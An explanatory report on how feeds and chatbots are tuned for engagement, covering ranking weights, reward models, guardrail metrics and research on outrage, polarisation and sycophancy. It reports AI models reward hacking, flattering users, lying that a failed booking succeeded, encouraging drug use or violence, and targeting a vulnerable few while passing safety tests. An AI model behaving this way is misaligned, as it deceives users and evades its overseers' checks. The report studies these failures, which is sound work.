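# Keeping AI tools from optimising for outrage, division or addiction: how such limits are specified and checked

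## What does an engagement-driven AI tool optimise?

Companies tune social media feeds, chatbots and companion apps, largely automatically, to raise engagement, which is whatever users do that a system can count, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Anger at a stranger, contempt for the other political side and a habit the user would rather be rid of can all raise those counts. Engineers, researchers and lawmakers have therefore looked for guardrails, meaning limits that a system must stay within while it raises engagement. Judging any such limit requires knowing what the software maximises, which differs between two families of tool.

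A feed ranks posts or videos made by other people for each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all run feeds. A chatbot such as ChatGPT generates its own replies, and a companion app such as Replika or Character.ai is a chatbot that people talk to mainly for company or entertainment. The commercial motive is clearest for feeds. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Feeds* that a platform funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer, that the extra activity also improves its ad targeting, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

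### How a feed scores a post

Moehring and colleagues describe four stages that a post passes through before it reaches the screen. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation uses lightweight computation to cut the remainder, which can be billions of items, to a shortlist. The ranker then gives each shortlisted post a numeric score and sorts by it, and a re-ranking step adjusts the order for other goals, such as variety. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walkthrough of the code that X published in August 2026, a few thousand posts enter this process on X, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the user.

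Engagement comes in through the score. For each post the ranker estimates, from past behaviour, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, pass it on and so forth. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that fixes how much the action counts, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

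*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents with a formula of this kind that combines likes, comments, plays and expected playing time. X's formula has about sixty terms. For the August release, *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (The Space Lab, 2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link.

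Suppose two posts compete for the top of one user's feed (the probabilities are invented). Post A shows a neighbour's garden, and the ranker gives it a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B accuses the local council of corruption, and the ranker gives it a 6% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply.

| | Likes at 0.5, replies at 5 | Likes at 0.5, replies at 1 |
|---|---|---|
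| Post A (garden) | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Post B (council) | 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23 | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |

With X's August weights, B ranks first. Cutting the reply weight from 5 to 1 puts A first, even though the posts and the user are the same. The order flips at a reply weight of about 2.3. The formula doesn't measure whether the replies to B would be thoughtful or furious.

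Some weights are negative. X's August code gave a report a weight of −234, so if B also carried a one-in-two-thousand chance of a report, its score would fall from 0.23 to about 0.11 and A would lead again. When that figure came out, some people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the weights multiply the predicted chance that one viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. Reports are so rare that only a very large weight lets them affect the score.

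Employees usually choose the weights based on experiments, user surveys and their own judgement, as Milli and colleagues note. They also keep changing them. In 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, but the code left out the weights because staff adjusted them too often, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A reply then counted for 27 times as much as a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026 the ratio was five to one. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which a user called Mick interprets each new release, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December.

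The score depends on predicted probabilities as well as the published weights. These probabilities come from models trained on users' data, and Narayanan pointed out that Twitter could not release those models without breaching users' privacy. X's 2026 release was far larger, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the company withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

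A like is a proxy for something harder to measure, which is whether the user values the post on reflection. Milli and colleagues worked out which weights would serve users best if that value were the aim. In their model, each action has a "value-faithfulness", which is how much more likely the user is to take it on a better item than on a worse one, and a variance, which is the error in predicting it. If creators do not try to game the ranking, the best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance. A faithful signal that is hard to predict may therefore deserve less weight than a cruder one that is easy to predict. No one has shown that Facebook based its weights on such a calculation. When the company introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of a thumbs-up, and internal evidence later linked the angry reaction's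 weight to more toxicity and misinformation.

### How companies tune a chatbot

A chatbot writes new answers rather than ranking existing posts, so engagement has to influence it through training. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then fine-tunes the model on good answers written by people or other models, and afterwards applies reinforcement learning. In this step, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the highly rated answers more likely.

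Training needs far more ratings than people could supply, so companies build a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Human raters see two answers to the same conversation and pick one. The reward model scores each answer, and its training adjusts the scores until the gap between them matches the raters' choices. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first answer is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the first score minus the second. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

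Much then depends on what the raters judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators at Meta, which runs AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, ranked answers by how engaging they were. The team also trained models on real users' behaviour. One of these predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and another predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up. These two models helped select the answers used to train the next version.

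Changing a single weight in a chatbot's training objective can change its manner. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on an answer, as users do for about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with different weights on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3).

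In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and 28% at the highest, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The tone became bubblier, and the version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye needlessly, because users in the training data had tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system improves the proxy without improving what the proxy stands for. Repeated goodbyes are unlikely to keep people talking for longer, so here the hack worked against engagement too.

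An edit to a weight in a feed's formula takes effect immediately. Changing a weight used in a chatbot's training means training the model again, which in this experiment took 256 high-end processors a day or two per round. The finished model doesn't contain that weight as a separate number that an engineer could look up or reduce.

To find out whether a new version raises engagement, companies run an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. Meta's character team typically gave 10% of traffic the new model and 10% the current one, then compared the groups' breadth and depth of engagement over seven days. Breadth was the share of periods in which a user engaged at all, averaged over users. Depth was the average amount of engagement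 among those who engaged. Seven of the eight models that the team released after the public launch beat the one before. The model with the largest gain in breadth raised it by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. A week is long enough to detect a change of that size, but too short to show how users' habits develop.

### Objectives, constraints and guardrail metrics

An objective is the quantity an optimiser maximises. For a video app, it might be the number of minutes a user will probably watch. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, even if that lowers the objective. For example, the app must choose an ordering in which users will probably mark fewer than 1% of the videos "not interested". A guardrail metric is a number that people monitor, with a threshold it may not cross. The app's makers might cancel any launch if its A/B test shows that the share of users still watching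 at three in the morning rises by more than half a percent.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube ranker that maximises a measure of long-term user satisfaction while keeping each of several secondary goals above a minimum level. A negative weight like X's −234 only lowers a post's score, so a higher chance of other responses can offset it. Post B lost first place because of a small risk of a report, but it would regain first place if its chance of a reply rose from 4% to 6%, even with the risk unchanged.

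Meta's character team added a guardrail metric after one version of its chatbot failed. Before each launch, the team measured how often its reward model scored the new version's answers above the old one's. On conversations from real users, the rate for successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. For the twelfth version it was 70.7% on those conversations but only 43.7% on internal test conversations, and in the live test engagement breadth barely moved while engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Training had led the chatbot to give answers that the reward model could not score reliably. The team then set a ceiling of 65%, and the next three versions increased engagement again. The ceiling protects engagement from errors in the reward model. Separate checks screened for unsafe content, but a limit on compulsive use would need its own metric.

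### Three levels of optimisation

Engagement can shape a product through the trained model, the weights given to different signals, and the company's decisions about what to launch. The model learns whatever patterns predict a click or earn a high reward, without an engineer writing them down. People choose the signal weights with the company's metrics in mind.

Choosing which version of a model to launch is also a form of optimisation, and Nie and colleagues openly describe it as one. No formula links a model's internal settings to how often users come back, so the team could not train on that directly. Instead, over fifteen versions, it used ratings and user behaviour to estimate which changes would bring users back more often, made those changes, tested the result and repeated the process. A company that never trained on engagement but always kept whichever version did best in the A/B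 test would also be optimising for whatever that test measured.

Managers set the goal that guides launch decisions. Jonathan Stray, in the Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, reconstructs how this worked at Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, and staff turned this into a predictive model and a new term in the feed's objective. A related change to Facebook's video product cut time spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, which shows that a company can choose to accept less engagement. Facebook published no evaluation of whether users were better off.

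Because the levels are separate, a guardrail at one level can fail because of another. X's weights include a penalty for reports, but it depends on the model's forecast of reports, so a furious post that nobody is likely to report escapes it.

A fuller example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them more than the facts warranted. It also sometimes fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI, the model's primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. That signal remained in place, but the update weakened its influence by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes.

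OpenAI could still have caught the problem when deciding whether to launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went with the users in the A/B test, who liked the new version. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o had learned largely from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day, and that some staff had warned against overusing such signals.

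OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. That October, its executives declared a "code orange" over competition and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to a New York Times report summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Code Red Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. Such a target does not change any reward signal, but it gives a team a reason to prefer one candidate version over another.

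## Does optimising for engagement produce outrage, division and compulsive use?

A target for daily users does no harm if people return because the product serves them well. But people also click, reply and return on impulses they would disown on reflection, and software that learns only from behaviour cannot directly distinguish these impulses from considered choices. It could therefore promote outrage, division and compulsive use even if nobody chose that outcome. There is good evidence that optimising feeds for engagement promotes angry content, but only weak evidence that it causes lasting hostility between political camps. Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from simulations.

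### Impulses and considered preferences

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan illustrate the gap between them in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

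The paper's model assumes a platform that aims only to benefit the user but can observe only behaviour. The user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model treats the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. Posts or videos arrive one at a time. After each one, the user impulsively continues to the next with probability p, which the paper calls the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay.

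The reflective side's interest in the session survives each item with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v to the user on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. Once the interest has run out, further items are worth nothing but still cost W, and the user remains until impulse lets go. On average the interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items and impulse then holds the user for another p/(1 − p), which gives:

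expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side can foresee this, so the user stays away altogether if the expected benefit is negative. The table uses invented numbers, with v at 1.5 and W at 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
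| Holds interest for longer | 0.923 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Session length rises from 11 items to 14 whether content holds the user's interest for longer or is only more moreish. An A/B test that counts items would show the same result for both changes, although the first raises the user's benefit to 5.5 and the second lowers it to 1. If the content becomes slightly more moreish still, the user quits for good, just after engagement was at its highest. The formula for session length does not include the value of the content, v, so a platform could double the value of every item and see no change in session length among people who already visit.

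The model shows that harm can arise without greed, but it can't show how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that some content is more like salad than chips, and for that content longer sessions do mean happier users.

People respond differently to what tempts them than to what they would like to want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared an algorithm that recommended what people actually wanted with one that recommended what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that caters to impulses may therefore eventually lose customers, even if it gets more clicks at first.

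### What Twitter's ranking added

Hostile posts tend to attract a lot of engagement, but that alone doesn't show that the ranking algorithm makes feeds more hostile. People may follow hostile accounts because they like them, in which case even an unranked feed would be full of angry posts. A fair test has to compare what the algorithm shows users with what the accounts they follow have posted.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison, made on Twitter in February 2023. The 806 American participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets their ranked timeline would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions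 about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The study reports effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers varied within the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. A positive number means the ranked timeline scored higher.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
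| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets in the ranked timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD in each case. The algorithm's political tweets were hostile in this way 46% of the time, compared with 38% in the chronological timeline. Reading the ranked tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side.

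The last row of the table is the closest match to the chips. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the site longer, but users wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen without it. This mismatch appeared only for political tweets. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which also made them a little happier.

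Milli and colleagues then tried a timeline based on stated preferences, re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted more like them. This reduced anger and hostility overall, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, and fewer tweets from political opponents remained. A feed that faithfully served people's stated preferences could therefore still be divisive. The test is only a rough guide to what a platform could achieve, since a real ranker has far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

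The audit supports the claim that the ranking system caused the differences in content and immediate reactions, because each user's two timelines came from the same moment and the same list of followed accounts. The results also held when GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged the tweets in place of the readers. But the comparison covers everything the ranking system did, including adding accounts the user did not follow, so it can't link the anger to any single signal. The participants came from a site for paid online tasks and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

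### Replies as a suspect

If one signal is mainly responsible, replies are a natural candidate, because people often reply to argue. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for evidence of this on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal achievement. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from the ranked "For You" feed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

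The researchers then measured how well the order of a person's own values matched the order of values in different sets of posts. Their measure, a rank correlation, is 1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. The accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted ran slightly in the opposite direction, at −0.15. Likes and reposts agreed with people's values, but replies hardly did:

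| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may be involved. When a Democrat replies angrily to a post that offends them, the ranker treats the reply as a strong sign of interest and shows them more such posts, which provoke more replies. The loop would affect Democrats more because posts expressing values closer to Republicans' attract most of the engagement on X.

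This explanation fits the data, but the data on replies are limited. The researchers had 961 usable instances of engagement from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those, or about 65, were replies. Nobody tested the explanation by changing the weight on replies, and the researchers call for a causal test. In a second round of data collection, the match for Republicans was slightly positive, so the reversal may be confined to Democrats.

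Publicity for the study overstated its results. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* states that disagreeable posts draw more engagement than agreeable ones. But agreeable posts drew more likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies. The study also measured values rather than anger, and a post can clash with someone's values without angering them.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has given the reply theory some support. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier responded that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in feeds. Bier also said that X had recently boosted the model's effect fifteenfold for posts by friends, and that ragebait had then fallen by an order of magnitude. A fall that large would be strong evidence that the reply signal mattered,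 but Bier's statement is the only evidence for it.

### Rankings that learn from their most active users

A ranker can also favour extreme material because of who engages. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, sets out a theoretical model in which people with extreme views like and share more than moderates do, so any ranking that rewards likes and shares gives them extra influence.

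*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested a version of this idea on people. Participants saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one and could then "highlight" it, much as they might like or share a post. Each click moved the article up the list for later participants. In the paper's model, a plain click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η points, where the platform chooses η. The highest value of η the researchers considered was 100, which makes a click followed by a highlight count as much as 101 plain clicks.

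The experiment compared a neutral ranking, which ignored highlights and showed everyone the same list, with one that strongly rewarded highlights and gave left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers separate lists. Under the second ranking, people clicked on more extreme articles, and the articles read by left-leaning and right-leaning readers differed more. Articles that extreme readers favoured rose up the lists, where more moderate readers saw and clicked on them.

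The researchers fully controlled the objective in this experiment, unlike in the audits of Twitter and X, so it gives direct causal evidence about a ranking rule. But it changed two features at once, the reward for highlights and the personalised lists, and only simulations separate their effects. It also recorded what people chose to read on a small research site, and did not test whether their opinions changed.

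### Why attitudes may not follow

The best-known test of whether replacing engagement ranking makes users less hostile to their political opponents took place during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The switch changed the political content these users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on this hostility (known as affective polarization) or on political attitudes up to three months later.

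*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on X, run without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

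Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on current issues to the right by 0.12. For instance, 41% of users who switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching the ranking algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarization or party loyalty, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects.

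The shift in opinions shows that a feed algorithm can change what people think, but it doesn't show that optimising for engagement caused the shift. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists and demoted news organisations. Either an engagement objective or an owner's preferences could produce that pattern.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to changes in whom people followed. Users who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. These users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. Turning an algorithm off therefore doesn't return people to the feed they would have had without it. This may be why the Meta experiment, which only turned the algorithm off, found no change in political attitudes.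 It can't fully explain the results for affective polarization, which did not change on X even when the algorithm was switched on.

Differences in what was measured, and when, also help to reconcile the audit with the field experiments. The audit asked people how they felt about their opponents immediately after reading a tweet, whereas the field experiments asked about their general feelings weeks later. Real irritation can fade in that time. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that views on current issues shift faster than deep political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

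The change in exposure was also modest. Political posts made up about half of the ranked feed in the X experiment and slightly less of the chronological one. Combining those shares with the audit's figures for hostility gives, very roughly, 23 hostile political posts per hundred in the ranked feed and 18 in the chronological feed. Five extra posts in every hundred might not do much to change someone who has argued about politics for twenty years. A more targeted experiment, which moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds, did shift affective polarization.

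Experiments on individuals also miss any effect that reaches everybody. Suppose politicians and commentators learn to write angrier posts because engagement ranking rewards them. Users on the chronological feed would read those posts too, so comparing them with users on the ranked feed would show no difference even if the whole platform had become more hostile. Milli and colleagues note that their own audit may understate the long-term effect on content for this reason. Nobody has yet measured the size of this platform-wide effect, so it can't be assumed to support the claim that ranking polarizes people.

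Engagement ranking on Twitter amplified hostile content and produced small, immediate changes in how people felt about their opponents. But the experiments have not shown that ordinary engagement ranking makes people more hostile over weeks or months.

### More use is not yet compulsive use

There is even less evidence on compulsive use of feeds. In the X experiment, 82% of chronological-feed users who switched to the ranked feed used the platform at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who did not switch. The ranked feed held people's attention better, but the researchers found no effect on life satisfaction and did not ask whether people were using X more than they wanted to.

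Other experiments have paid people to stop using social media. Kleinberg and colleagues note that those who stopped did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. Their model predicts this for users who stay on a platform out of impulse after losing interest. The evidence is indirect, though, because quitting a platform removes contact with friends, news and notifications as well as the ranking. To show that engagement ranking causes compulsive use, an experiment would have to vary the ranking and measure loss of control, which requires a definition of addiction that goes beyond hours spent.

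### Do people reward a chatbot for flattering them?

Optimising for engagement could teach a chatbot harmful behaviour if users reward that behaviour and training on those rewards can discover it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond to sycophancy.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models sided with users. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had voted that the writer was at fault. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases. In another test, users described potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

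The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a chatbot set up to be sycophantic about as often as commercial models are, and half used one set up not to be. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were afterwards about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

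They also rated its answers as 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The results were similar in the other experiment, where participants read about an invented conflict and imagined themselves in it. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the damage.

People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so sycophancy must have caused these differences. But the experiments only asked people about their intentions immediately after one conversation. They did not follow anyone to see whether they came back, or whether they came to rely on the chatbot against their own wishes, so "dependence" in the paper's title is too strong a word. The results do show that people can rate a chatbot more highly, and say they are more willing to return to it, when it gives worse advice.

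### What training on approval can teach

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model would learn this through training. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers as those users might. Training then made highly rated answers more likely, and the researchers repeated this cycle several times.

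The model had already received safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all the tests. Within a few cycles, it had learned to act harmfully when doing so earned approval. It encouraged simulated users who wanted support for drug use or violence, and agreed with political views however extreme. In one task, it had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

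Such a chatbot may be hard to catch even if most people would object to it, because it can limit its bad behaviour to those who wouldn't. The researchers tested this by running a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from clues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with the other 98%. This follows from the objective, because a model that can tell its users apart can gain approval from the few who reward bad advice without losing any from everyone else.

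Adding conversations from safety training did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful examples helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the trained model moved from outright lies to subtler attempts to put the user off travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the most harmful models, and none for the model that targeted 2% of users.

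Comparing the same model before and after training shows that the training caused the harm. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had written the weakness into them. The experiment shows that an optimiser can find and exploit such a weakness, but not how many people have it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough for a model to learn to exploit it, and their result for 2% of users supports this. When Meta trained its assistant to earn heart reactions from real users, the published side effects, such as needless goodbyes, were much milder.

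### Models that compete for an audience

Language models also write posts that feeds rank. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies what happens when a model is trained to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote social media posts based on news articles. Twenty simulated readers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, picked the post they preferred from each pair. El and Zou trained each model on its winning posts and, in a second method, on the readers' explanations as well. They repeated the experiment with sales pitches and election messages.

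The result that attracted the most attention, a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation, comes from one model, Qwen, trained with the readers' explanations. Its posts beat those of the untrained version in 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training also made Llama's posts more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that making social media posts more popular generally requires disinformation.

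The election results are more direct evidence about division. After training, both models used more populist rhetoric, in which a candidate defends the people against an enemy. One message that had praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution now accused the "radical progressive left" of attacking it. The share of populist messages rose modestly, from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 12.5% rise in populism, but these figures come from different models. Qwen, which had the 12.5% rise, gained only 2.4 points in vote share.

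El and Zou also tested one trained model on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that training on simulated customers can make a model more persuasive to real ones. The test covered only sales, so it doesn't show that real readers reward disinformation or populism. As with Williams and colleagues, the causal evidence is about how training changes a model, and the link to real audiences remains an assumption.

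### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case involving a chatbot in public use. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' ratings. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, describes what the company hoped to gain.

According to the investigation, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had made daily and weekly return rates the main measures of success. OpenAI tested several versions of the update, and one known internally as "HH" did best because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone gave HH a "vibe check" and warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway. After a public backlash, OpenAI went back to the March version, which had its own problems with sycophancy.

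OpenAI wrote that users in the A/B test liked the new version, while the investigation reports that they returned to it more often. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of users' immediate response than to the judgement of people who had examined the model's responses. The training reward and the launch decision also favoured the same behaviour, so correcting only one might not have been enough.

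The A/B test is valuable evidence about cause and effect because it involved real users and random assignment. It indicates that a markedly sycophantic model can get more return visits than the model it is tested against. But the update changed several things at once, so the test can't show that sycophancy drew people back. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which varied sycophancy deliberately, make that explanation more plausible.

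The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life. One update does not explain all of this. By March, before HH appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already receiving emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before, and some of their conversations with it involved delusions.

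Case reports like these can show that a chatbot encouraged someone's delusions, but not how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. Estimating that would require randomly giving large groups of users more or less sycophantic versions and comparing the groups' mental health. The return rates that OpenAI used to choose between versions could not be used for this estimate, because a person in crisis who talks to the chatbot every day counts as a success.

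## What does it mean not to optimise for something?

OpenAI did not add a reward for flattery in its April 2025 update, yet the updated model flattered its users. A company in that position could say its chatbot does not optimise for sycophancy, just as a feed company could say its ranker does not optimise for outrage. Such a claim can mean at least four things, and it may be true in one sense and false in another.

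Consider a feed whose only objective is replies. The ranker predicts how likely the user is to reply to each post and sorts by that probability, and nothing in the system measures anger. Suppose a researcher asks one user every evening whether they felt angry at a person or group that day, and counts 12 angry days in a month. (All figures for this feed are invented.)

| Meaning of the claim | What it requires | The reply-maximising feed |
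|---|---|---|
| Omission | Outrage is not a term in the objective | Passes |
| Means | The system does not use outrage to raise its objective | Fails if it gains replies by making people angry |
| Limit | Outrage stays under a fixed level, say 10 angry days a month | Fails, with 12 |
| Baseline | The system causes no more outrage than a stated alternative | Depends on the alternative |

### Leaving outrage out of the objective

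Omission is easy to check when a company publishes its formula, but it gives little assurance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens to the things an objective leaves out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The machine maximises an objective that counts only some of these attributes.

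Their example is a feed whose true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on a screen. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Revenue is easy to measure, but measuring quality or diversity is costly, and measuring well-being is extremely difficult. The table uses invented numbers that satisfy the constraint to show one possible path from a chronological feed that starts out diverse and healthy.

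| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the objective and the true value rise together, because the feed began with little of what the objective counts. After the midpoint they diverge. The last step adds only 0.1 to the objective and lowers the true value by 1.9. The machine takes that step anyway, because its objective doesn't include diversity or well-being.

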